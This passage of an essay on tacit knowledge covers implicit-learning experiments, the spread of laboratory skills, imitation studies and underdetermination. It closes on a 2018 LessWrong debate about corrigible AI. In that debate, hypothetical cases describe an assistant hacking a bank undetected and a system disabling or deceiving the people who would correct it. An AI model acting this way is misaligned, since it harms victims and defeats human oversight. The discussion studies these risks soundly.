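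Suppose that people see 24 screens in this final test and say whether each is old or new. Guessing gives an average of 12 right answers. Suppose also that people are slightly aware of the repeats, so that the true average is 13, with a standard deviation of 3 between individuals. If a researcher tests 16 people, their average has a standard error of 3/√16 = 0.75, and the usual significance test will count that average as above chance only if it exceeds about 13.6. That happens in roughly one study out of four. The other three find "no significant awareness", although people are slightly aware. With 100 people, the threshold falls to about 12.6, and about nine studies out of ten would detect the awareness.

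The same 16 people's search times are easier to interpret because each person's average comes from hundreds of searches. If the speed advantage on repeated screens equals one standard deviation, a study with 16 people will detect it about 96% of the time. Most studies of this size would therefore report clear learning and no awareness.

Experiments on learning without awareness seem to have missed awareness that was present. Vadillo and colleagues pooled 67 experiments, none of which had found significant awareness on its own, and found that people scored above chance on tests of awareness by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average experiment had about a 20% chance of detecting awareness. The article in Discover points out that scientists usually demand strong evidence before accepting that an effect exists, but much less before reporting that they found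 none. This convention makes them too ready to accept a discovery that depends on finding no effect, such as no awareness.

A later meta-analysis, *Unconscious or underpowered*, covered a task in which the target appears more often in one quarter of the screen. Vicente-Conesa, Giménez-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious*, report that this meta-analysis also found significant awareness in the pooled data, although most individual studies were too small to detect it.

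These meta-analyses show that people as a group often know something about the regularity, but not that this knowledge makes them faster. Scores on the awareness test usually don't correlate with the speed advantage, which suggests that the two may be separate. But short awareness tests are unreliable, which would weaken the correlation even if the two were related. Because of this unreliability, researchers also can't establish learning without awareness by removing everyone who passes the test and showing that the rest still learned. Someone with a true score of 13 will sometimes get 11 by bad luck and be counted as "unaware".

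### Larger samples and better questions

Vicente-Conesa and colleagues tested 80 students in each of three experiments, compared with an average of 23 in well-known earlier studies of the task. The students looked for an odd shape among eight arranged in a ring, such as a diamond among circles. On two-thirds of the trials, one of the other shapes had a different colour and drew attention. This distractor appeared in one place 65% of the time, and the students responded about 80 milliseconds faster when it was there than elsewhere.

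Earlier researchers had taken this for unconscious learning. But when the students in the first experiment had to pick the distractor's usual place, 58% chose correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Those who were wrong tended to choose a neighbouring place, and only one of the 79 students chose the opposite side of the circle. Vicente-Conesa and colleagues suggest that people may hold rough beliefs that are partly correct. A student who thinks the distractor is usually near the top can ignore it quite well and still fail to name the exact place.

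Some evidence does suggest that the learning was unconscious. In the third experiment, students estimated that the distractor had appeared in its most frequent location only 15 to 20% of the time, not much above an equal share. They may also have chosen the right location on a hunch that came from unconscious knowledge. Vicente-Conesa and colleagues admit that their data can't rule this out, but reply that if failing an awareness test counts as proof of unconscious learning, and passing it is compatible with unconscious learning too, the test can't settle whether learning was unconscious.

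They think a more promising approach is to change what people know and see whether their performance changes. Two earlier studies did this, one by marking the distractor's usual place with a cue on every trial, the other by telling people to keep track of where it appeared. Keeping track improved people's answers in the awareness test, but neither the cue nor the instruction helped them ignore the distractor. This seems to me better evidence for unconscious learning than any questionnaire on which people fail to show awareness, and it resembles Berry and Broadbent's finding that explaining the factory to people did not improve their control of it.

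Han, Thompson and Reber (2025), in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, used a task with the same advantage. Circles move down the screen towards four targets, and the player presses a key as each one arrives. Their order contains a hidden sequence of 12. The computer adjusts the speed to keep accuracy around 80%. The researchers measure how much more accurate the player is on the practised sequence than on unfamiliar ones. In earlier work, people who memorised the sequence beforehand did no better, probably because the circles come too fast for deliberate recall to help.

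Across four experiments, groups reliably learned each new sequence. But the people who learned most from one sequence were not the ones who learned most from the next, even though measures such as processing speed showed the usual stable differences between people. Han and colleagues suggest that everyone learns from practice at a similar rate. That may be right, but the learning measure subtracts one accuracy score from another, which makes it noisy, and noise could also hide real differences.

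### Language without rules

The evidence is weaker for language-like regularities. Williams and Xue (2024), in *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, taught English speakers four invented words for "the". Participants learned that *gi* and *ro* go with near things and *ul* and *ne* with far ones. Nobody told them that the choice also depended on whether the thing was alive, as in patting *gi* dog but knocking over *ro* vase. After 48 sentences with pictures, they had to choose between phrases such as *gi* bees and *ro* bees, having encountered bees only with *ul*.

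Of the 89 people whose results counted, 54 showed no awareness of the rule, even when the researchers explained it and asked if they had noticed it. These 54 still chose correctly 59.6% of the time on the first set of new combinations. On a second set they scored 53.4%, which was not significantly above chance. The 35 aware participants scored around 75% on both.

After each choice, participants said whether they had guessed, followed an intuition or relied on memory. If they were using a rule unconsciously, their guesses should have been right more often than chance, but they were not. Only answers they attributed to intuition or memory beat chance, and only on the first set. Williams and Xue suspected that a test sentence about bees among wild flowers reminded people of an earlier one about *gi* flies under a tree. To check, they asked 33 other people how strongly each test item reminded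 them of the training items with the correct word. These ratings accounted for 61.5% of the variation in accuracy between items. There were only eight items and the researchers thought of the analysis afterwards, so the figure could easily change. If it holds up, the participants had not learned a rule, even unconsciously.

Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, looked for grammar learning in reaction times, a measure that doesn't require conscious judgement. Participants clicked on three items in turn, and an earlier item predicted the last one. In three experiments with 28, 38 and 32 people, the researchers found no convincing evidence that participants as a group had learned the connection. Three people in the first experiment and seven in the second did seem to have learned it, but they also did very well when asked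 to complete or judge sequences, so they probably knew the pattern consciously.

Small samples make these results uncertain too. In the first two experiments, responses to rule-breaking sequences differed from the rest in the expected direction, but the differences narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056 and 0.062). Jenkins and colleagues think the task itself may be the problem, because searching for one item at a time could distract people from the sequence.

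In a companion study, *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024) had people reproduce sequences of shapes from memory. Grammatical sequences did not become easier to recall than ungrammatical ones, either in the laboratory or online. Yet participants showed learning when asked directly whether sequences followed the pattern. If their knowledge had been unconscious, one would expect it to show up in the recall test rather than in their answers to direct questions. However, the direct questions came last, after people had seen more of the sequences.

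### From half an hour to a career

Williams and Xue's experiment took about 25 minutes, whereas chick sexers learn for years. A score of 60% after 48 sentences is therefore a poor guide to what people can absorb over a decade. People who rely on a few remembered examples at first might later form something more like a rule. Williams and Xue point out that their participants had no time to consolidate what they had learned.

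These experiments test whether people can learn a regularity they were never aware of. Experts may also acquire tacit knowledge by learning something consciously and then losing access to it through practice. A surgeon who has lost access to a step in this way has tacit knowledge even if Shanks and St. John are right about every experiment they reviewed.

The requirements for unconscious knowledge are also stricter than the definition of tacit knowledge. A volunteer who recognizes MX as wrong when he sees it, but doesn't mention it when asked how he decides, is aware of the pair by the standard of a recognition test. Someone who interviews him to learn what he knows still won't learn about the pair. Experiments on artificial grammars suggest that such omissions are common, and that better questions can recover much of what people leave out.

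But these experiments can't tell us whether some knowledge is beyond words, because researchers can build an artificial grammar or a simulated factory only from rules they can state. The nearest thing to an exception is the resemblances between scenes that people used in place of the rules. Williams and Xue could state their rule about living things in a sentence, but they had to ask people which scenes reminded them of which. Resemblances computed from word statistics in an earlier study had failed to predict the effect for individual items.

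## How skills pass from person to person

Volunteers in a grammar experiment each learn alone from strings on a page, but outside the laboratory people usually learn a skill from somebody who already has it. Researchers can therefore also study tacit knowledge by tracing who managed to copy a skill, from whom, and after what kind of contact. Such studies may show whether a learner has to share the teacher's understanding. If people regularly copy skills they understand poorly, a machine may be able to learn a skill without understanding it as the demonstrator does.

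### Copying a laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, soon known as the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere, because electricity tends to jump across dense gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The new laser was not large or expensive, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

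Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the lasers or were trying to, and interviewed the scientists there. Later he visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. A laser suits this kind of study because it either works or doesn't, so there is little doubt about whether a laboratory has learned to build one.

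Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who went to work there for a while. Talking to someone well informed wasn't enough. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built the laser.

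In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, which a builder working from a circuit diagram naturally puts on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode is then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) is too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame.

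Some builders were held back by a false belief rather than a missing fact. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had made a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

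Collins concluded that skills do not pass through the written word, but his evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that these skills had not passed through the documents written so far. The position of a capacitor is easy to describe once someone knows that it matters, and some of the help came by telephone, in words alone. Much of this knowledge was relational, in terms of Collins's later division.

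Secrecy could also explain why the documents failed. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts answered visitors' questions but did not always volunteer other information. One scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". If authors withhold details, their readers' failure is not evidence that the details can't be written down.

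Collins reported all this himself, but he argued that secrecy was only part of the explanation, because the builders could not have disclosed everything that mattered even if they had wanted to. One of the laser's developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up when they could not find out why.

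A fairer test of written instructions would use ones whose authors wanted readers to succeed. One later article came close, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Collins published before the outcome was known.

### Greased threads

For his second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins watched some of the work himself. Physicists at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, or Q, which measures how long an object rings after being struck. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors were interested because mirrors with a high Q would make the detectors more sensitive. The Moscow group reported values up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody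 elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

To make the measurement, a physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and records how quickly the vibration dies away. Energy leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it, and any remaining air. These leaks make the Q look lower than it is, so the skill lies in preventing them.

A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the team tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q much above 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in 1999, and after a further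 week the team measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The American sapphire rules out one rival explanation, that the Russians had special crystals. But Checkhov also supplied a very fine Chinese silk thread, whereas the Glasgow team had been using steel piano wire, and the thread might have brought some of the improvement even without his help.

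Some of what the team learned from Checkhov could be stated in a sentence. He hung his crystals on very short threads, and he didn't pump the chamber down fully until the final run, which halved the waiting time and allowed more attempts. Details like these can go unsaid because the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told them and the learner doesn't know to ask, an obstacle Collins calls mismatched salience.

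The grease was harder to put into words. The Moscow group mentioned in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The crystal wobbles if there is too much grease, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team took up the ear method and found that only some people had the right skin for it, so they recorded a switch from "George-grease" back to "Fred-grease" in their notebook. One of them told Collins that he could judge the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, and that there was "a feel for what's enough". Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, which people convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel it. The team might have been able to measure the right amount with a microscope,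 but nobody seems to have needed to.

The team's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, while Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed it. The visits had also convinced them that the Russian results were real, long before they had seen a high reading. This suggests another rival explanation, that people who are sure something can be done keep trying for longer and may succeed through the extra effort alone. Collins proposes that papers should state how many months and how many runs a measurement took, so that readers know when not to give up. If he is right, part of what the visits conveyed could be published in a journal. An Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian results independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

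Evidence that a skill passed tacitly would be strongest if written instructions failed even though the writers wanted them to work, the learners had the same materials, personal contact then succeeded, and nobody could say afterwards what had made the difference. Neither case meets all these conditions. In both, Collins could describe much of what had been missing, and only the amount of grease and the degree of care came close to being impossible to describe.

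### Novices with a language model

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices do better at laboratory work when they can ask a language model questions as well as search the internet. In their randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of these 77 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

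Nine successes are too few to show much about whether the novices needed manual practice rather than the verbal help the models gave. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial also did not separate tacit from explicit knowledge. Both groups could watch demonstrations on video, and both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also frequently gave wrong technical details, and a novice who follows a wrong instruction may fail however skilled she is with her hands. To isolate tacit skill, researchers would have to give every novice the same complete and correct instructions, and give half of them an experienced colleague as well. Newer models may get more of the details right, but even a clear success with them would not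 show how much of the skill had been tacit.

### A faster wheel

The developer with four contradictory theories had no settled understanding of his laser to pass on, yet other people learned to build it. Some anthropologists think this is normal. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, people arrive at good tools by copying what worked and keeping small improvements, often without knowing why they help. The rival cognitive niche hypothesis holds that people need to understand cause and effect to invent tools and pass them on.

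Derex and his colleagues compared the two in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which gives 20,736 different wheels. Two things determine the speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while a centre of mass that starts high and towards the front gives it a better initial push. These conflict somewhat, because moving a weight outwards to improve the push also makes the wheel harder to spin.

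The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and every student after the first in a chain saw the last two wheels the previous student had built and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to about 146 at the end of the fifth's. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. Scores on the ten questions did not rise, averaging 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 3.3.

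In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speed improved at much the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both principles, and 18 received one that was irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it. They did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other, presumably because they had seen fewer wheels that could teach them about it.

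Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, objected in Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding, and that "learners do not tinker at random". The students favoured sensible wheels, with the centre of mass in the middle or shifted up and forwards. They also saw how fast each wheel had gone, so they were doing more than copying. Perfect imitators would have passed on the first student's wheel unchanged. The experiment shows that a design can improve over a few generations while understanding does not, but it does not show that the design could have improved with no understanding at all.

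### Bow makers

Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) asked a similar question about a tool people depend on for food. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three imitate their elders making them. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the inside of the bow.

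The researchers compared the bow makers' answers with engineers' findings. The bow makers understood some trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did no better than younger ones, which suggests that decades of making and shooting bows had not filled the gaps in their understanding.

These answers may understate what the bow makers know. In Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory experiment, people who controlled the system well still answered questions about it badly. Similarly, a man who gives the wrong answer about his bowstring might still adjust it correctly when his arrows fly slowly. But that would be tacit knowledge of how to make a bow shoot better, not an explicit understanding of why the adjustment works. So it seems that people can learn to make excellent bows from others who could not fully explain them.

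The learners in these studies had much in common with their teachers. A Hadza boy presumably sees a string, a bow and an arrow much as his father does. Collins noted that the Moscow and Glasgow physicists already shared a broad language of science, which is why he found no deeper kind of tacit knowledge passing between them. These cases suggest that a learner can pick up a technique without a complete theory of why it works, but none involved a learner who from the start divided the situation into different parts than the teacher did.

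### Children who copy too much

A learner who doesn't know why a technique works can't tell which steps are safe to leave out. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, had young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary and children aged three to four watch a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the actions, such as tapping on the top, had no effect on the reward, which the learners could see when the box was transparent but not when it was opaque. According to the summary in Bownds (2006), *What makes young kids different from young chimps*, the chimpanzees left out the unnecessary steps once the box was transparent, but the children kept performing them.

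Other primatologists have questioned how much the chimpanzees had copied. Poking a stick into a hole comes naturally to them, so they may only have learned which hole to use. The children's behaviour appeared again in a later experiment, where three- and five-year-olds copied useless actions from a live adult whether or not they could see inside the box. After watching a video instead, the three-year-olds left those actions out but the five-year-olds still copied them, so children don't seem to outgrow copying too much quickly.

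Younger children can be more selective. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues argued that the infants had inferred that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while an adult holding a blanket had no choice. Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed a simpler explanation. Infants have to lean on their hands to bend that far forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are resting on the table.

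If Gergely and colleagues are right, the two findings fit together quite well. The adult who tapped the transparent box could easily have skipped the tapping, so a child might reasonably suppose that she did it for a reason, perhaps because that is how one opens such a box. On this reading, the children were trying to work out why the adult tapped the box as well as how it worked.

### Showing and doing

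If a demonstrator is trying to teach, it makes sense for the learner to look for a reason behind an odd action. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of preparing a chicken. A cook making dinner works as efficiently as she safely can, but if she is teaching a beginner, she may make sure the beginner sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour in this way. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid to reach one of three places. Half only had to get there, while the other half earned a bonus if a partner who watched their moves could find the place. For two of the places, some routes made the goal clearer than others, and each person went to each of these two places three times. People who were showing a partner the goal chose the clearer route an average of 1.82 times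 out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to get there.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid of coloured tiles on which some colours took away points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it made detours over the safe colours and even went back and forth between them. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned better from the people who were showing the task, even though it treated every demonstration as ordinary performance.

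A learner can gain still more by taking into account that the demonstrator is teaching. Suppose that two equally short routes lead across the grid, one over white tiles, which are always safe, and one over orange tiles, which are as likely to be dangerous as safe. Someone who is just doing the task takes either route, half the time each, if orange is safe, and always takes the white route if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees her take the white route should believe that orange is dangerous with probability

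1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3.

If she takes the orange route, the learner knows that orange is safe.

In the model of Ho and colleagues, a teacher thinks about this learner. She chooses each route with a probability proportional to

*P*(truth | route)^α,

which is how strongly the route would make the learner believe the truth, raised to a power α that expresses how strictly she picks the best demonstration. Take α = 1. If orange is safe, the orange route would convince the learner completely, while the white route would leave him only 1/3 confident, so she takes the orange route three times out of four. If orange is dangerous, she still always takes the white one.

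Now suppose the learner knows that she is teaching. When he sees the white route, he can reason that she would probably have crossed the orange tiles if they had been safe. His belief that orange is dangerous rises to

1 / (1 + ¼) = 4/5.

The probability that the learner assigns to the truth, averaged over both possibilities, is 67% if the demonstrator is only doing the task, 75% if she is teaching and he doesn't realise it, and 80% if she is teaching and he does. He gains the last five points by learning from what she chose not to do. But if he assumes she is teaching when she is only doing the task, he will be 80% sure of something when her route justifies only 67%.

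The calculation also assumes that teacher and learner have the same alternatives in mind. Ho and colleagues point out that 2, 18 and 202 teach the idea of even numbers better than 2, 2 and 2, which might only mean "the number 2". The more varied examples help a learner who is likely to make that mistake, but not one who is deciding between "even numbers" and "numbers below 1,000". If he assumes that a good teacher would have included a larger number to rule out "numbers below 1,000", he may wrongly settle on that rule, and with more confidence than if he hadn't thought the examples were chosen to teach him.

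## Arguments for and against the need for human concepts

A finite set of examples can fit many rules, and the examples alone do not determine which rule is right. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. A teacher who had given the examples 2, 18 and 202 could rule out "numbers below 1,000" by giving 4,000 as another example, but endless other rules would still fit, such as "even numbers other than 7,316". Underdetermination is the main philosophical reason for thinking that a machine must share something with the people it copies.

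### Grue emeralds and a closed door

Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented colour word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). With the end of 2030 as the cutoff, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But someone who accepts the first conclusion expects the emeralds miners find in 2031 to be green, while someone who accepts the second expects them to be blue.

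Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because which definitions need a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, so that it covers blue things examined before the date and green things not examined by then. A person who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue before the end of 2030 and bleen afterwards". Goodman thought people are right to prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in predictions. On his view, a learner needs to know something about the history of our language as well as about emeralds.

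Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives an arithmetical example of how the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. In the example, a person has never added a number as large as 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When she now says that 68 + 57 is 125, Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along, and argues that nothing in her past behaviour or her mind does. That conclusion is controversial, but even if it is false and she knows that she meant plus, a learner can't tell that from her past sums alone.

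A small example shows what the learner is missing. A medical receptionist has to decide whether to interrupt the doctor when someone calls. Her decision can depend on whether the problem is urgent, whether the doctor's door is closed, and whether the caller has an appointment. These three factors give 8 possible situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when to interrupt. A learner watches her during a week when the door is always open and sees all four open-door situations. The receptionist interrupts for every urgent call and no others.

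Sixteen of the 256 rules fit what the learner saw. If an urgent call comes in while the door is closed, the learner should interrupt under eight of those rules and should not under the other eight. To do better than guess, it needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some rules over others.

Suppose the learner picks the rule that mentions the fewest features. Only one single-feature rule fits, "interrupt if the call is urgent", and it also gives the receptionist's answer in all four closed-door situations.

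A second learner has the same preference for short rules but describes the office differently. Instead of urgency, it uses a feature called "mixed", which is present when the call is urgent or the door is closed, but not both. This loses no information, since anyone who knows whether a call is mixed and whether the door is closed can work out whether it is urgent. While the door is open, the mixed calls are exactly the urgent ones, so the second learner learns the rule "interrupt if the call is mixed". When the door is closed, this rule makes it interrupt the doctor for every call except the urgent ones.

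So a preference for simple rules helps only if the learner describes situations in terms that make the right rule simple. This is a good argument for giving a machine something like our concepts, but it doesn't show that the machine must have them. After two closed-door demonstrations, one urgent and one not, the second learner would have a single shortest rule, which is to interrupt if the door is open and the call is mixed, or if the door is closed and the call isn't mixed. That rule is clumsy, but it matches the receptionist in all eight situations. The second learner needs two extra demonstrations here because of its odd vocabulary, and it could need far more in an office with thousands of features.

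The second learner also would not have needed the extra demonstrations if it had assumed from the start that the door makes no difference. The learner has to share the receptionist's preference for the right rule over rival rules, at least in the situations it will meet. Sharing her concepts is one way to get that preference. The next section covers mathematical results about how much a learner can recover from demonstrations without such a preference.

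Shared concepts may not be enough either. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a machine that learns to predict what a camera will show in a world where a person sorts things into trees and other things. A convincing fake tree would fool this person, so the machine could have a use for two categories, "tree" and "thing this person will call a tree". If the examples include no fakes, the person's labels fit both categories. People understand both, so a machine with every human concept must still find out which one the labels refer to.

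### Bushes trimmed into elephants

The example rests on the assumption that the receptionist thinks in terms of urgency. The colleague who replaces her on Fridays might go by the caller's tone of voice instead and still rarely disagree with her. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into the shape of identical elephants, with the twigs and branches arranged differently inside each one. Other people can correct what a child says and does but can't see how the child arrives at it, so their corrections only make the outward results alike.

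If Quine is right, people learn from one another without having the same inner structure, so it would be strange to require more of a machine.

The philosopher Stephen Turner made a similar point against social theorists in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). Social theorists often explain why members of a group act alike by saying that the members share a practice or a set of tacit assumptions. Turner asked how the same tacit assumptions could pass from one person to another. An apprentice can learn only from the performances he sees and the corrections he receives. Each apprentice sees different performances in a different order and forms whatever habits satisfy the people around him, so apprentices' habits may differ a good deal as long as the results are acceptable. If so, Collins's collective tacit knowledge may be many people's separate habits, which constant correction keeps roughly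 similar, rather than a single thing that a society possesses and its members draw on.

But correction can only produce agreement in situations where someone has had a chance to correct. A driver who can't tell red from green may obey traffic lights for years by noticing whether the top or the bottom lamp is lit. He behaves just like other drivers until he comes to a junction where the lamps are side by side. An opponent of Quine and Turner would expect a machine to imitate well in ordinary conditions and then make a serious mistake in unusual ones.

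People also agree in cases where nobody has corrected them. Practically everyone who learned addition on small numbers gives 125 for 68 + 57, even if they have never had that sum marked. Quine offered an explanation in *Natural Kinds* (1969). He argued that nobody could learn a word from examples without an inborn sense of which things resemble each other, and he suggested that natural selection had given people a useful one.

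People share a biology, so they tend to respond alike even in cases where no one has corrected them. Turner's argument counts against a hidden shared culture, but it is compatible with this shared biology. A machine does not automatically share it. People with different inner habits usually agree about new cases, but this is therefore only weak evidence that a machine corrected in the same way would agree with them.

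### An assistant that means well

The disagreement is more pressing when the learner can do serious harm. In spring 2018, Alex Zhu, posting as zhukeepa, and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued about it on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018).

Dai's post was about a method Christiano had proposed for training powerful AI systems. A person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, which copies of the system answer, and the next version of the system learns to do what the whole group did. For security, each person in the group may see only a small piece of the task. Christiano wanted the resulting system to be corrigible, which Dai roughly defined as helping the user and keeping the user in control.

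Dai objected that splitting up tasks loses tacit knowledge. A translator knows a great deal that she can use only when she sees a whole sentence and its context, so a group in which each person sees one word can't use that knowledge. Dai thought the same was true of understanding what a user wants, and expected the system to read requests too literally without noticing that they were ambiguous. Christiano had already accepted that the system would lose some abilities when tasks were split. He hoped the system could learn the missing knowledge later from outside sources, including by asking people.

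Zhu's worry applied to machines more widely. He gave examples of knowledge that is essential to a task but very hard to convey:

- The founders of Google wanted a chief executive who was brilliant, technical and "a hippie at heart", which Zhu thought they could hardly have explained to a slick business-school graduate.
- Steve Ballmer worked alongside Bill Gates for two decades and then raised Microsoft's revenue as chief executive, but in Zhu's opinion he never understood developers, and the company lost its technical edge.
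- A very awkward man brought slips of paper with clever replies to a date and read from them when he didn't know what to say. A friend can easily get him to stop doing this. It is much harder to tell him what exactly is wrong with it, so that he also avoids other mistakes of the same kind.
- Image classifiers can go wrong when someone overlays a picture with a random-looking pattern. Zhu attributed this to their not understanding pictures as views of solid objects, as people do.

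The business stories are weak evidence, since many things besides a chief executive's concepts affect how a company does, and Zhu asked readers to check one of his claims about Google. The awkward man is a better example because he faces the same problem as the learner in the doctor's office. The advice he got fits both "no slips of paper" and "don't prepare your side of the conversation in advance". But he is human, as are Ballmer and the business-school graduate. Their failures suggest that a human mind is not enough to learn what another person knows, but they can't show whether one is necessary. The only example involving a machine is the image classifier.

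Christiano accepted that the examples "may be good evidence that humans have a lot of implicit knowledge". He also agreed that AI systems would probably generalise differently from people. But he denied that either point shows an AI must learn human representations to be safe.

Zhu then restated his view in four steps:

1. An AI needs to learn human representations in order to generalise as a human does.
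2. In sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, an AI that doesn't generalise as a human does will by default cause a catastrophe, even if it means no harm.
3. Many narrow tasks are exempt, such as playing Go, probably proving theorems, and a good deal of engineering.
4. An open-ended task is exempt to the extent that people can break it down into narrow tasks of this kind.

Zhu thought that Christiano agreed about the narrow tasks and about breaking tasks down. Dai's post gives a reason for caution about breaking tasks down, because deciding how to divide a task may itself take tacit knowledge. For example, a manager who asks one assistant to find the cheapest venue and another to book it may get a venue that is unsuitable for the event.

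Christiano answered by distinguishing good performance from control. He wanted good performance only in situations like those in training. If the situations change, developers can retrain the system on the new ones and accept some mistakes in the meantime. Control means that the system must never deliberately do something disastrous, such as disabling the people who would correct it, even in a new situation. Retraining would not help after such an act. But Christiano thought that making a system generalise like a human was not the only way to prevent such acts, "or even an especially promising strategy".

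Dai offered a case that falls between the two. A user asks an assistant to make money, and it hacks into a bank undetected because it doesn't know the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and an easy one for a capable system to avoid. In his view, the assistant would be escaping its user's control only if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise stop it.

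Zhu and Christiano disagree about whether well-meaning machines that generalise in unfamiliar ways will, by default, cause catastrophes in open-ended work. Christiano thought subtle, well-intentioned errors with catastrophic results were quite rare, and supposed that Zhu thought them extremely common. He may also have doubted the first step of the argument, because he had said earlier that sharing a person's representations was only one of the reasons a system might generalise reliably. But he didn't need to reject that step, because if harmless differences in generalisation greatly outnumber catastrophic ones, a machine can be unlike us in most ways and still be reasonably safe.

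Zhu argued that because a machine needs human-like representations to act as the demonstrator would in new situations (the second of the four claims set out at the beginning), it also needs them to avoid errors people would find serious (the fourth). Christiano replied that acting differently from the demonstrator is usually not a serious error.

Whether he is right depends on how often the assistant makes disastrous errors. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions in which any error would cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1% if it gets one in a million of these decisions wrong, and about 63% if it gets one in ten thousand wrong. Neither man estimated the error rate, and the examples don't provide one.

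### Knowing when to ask

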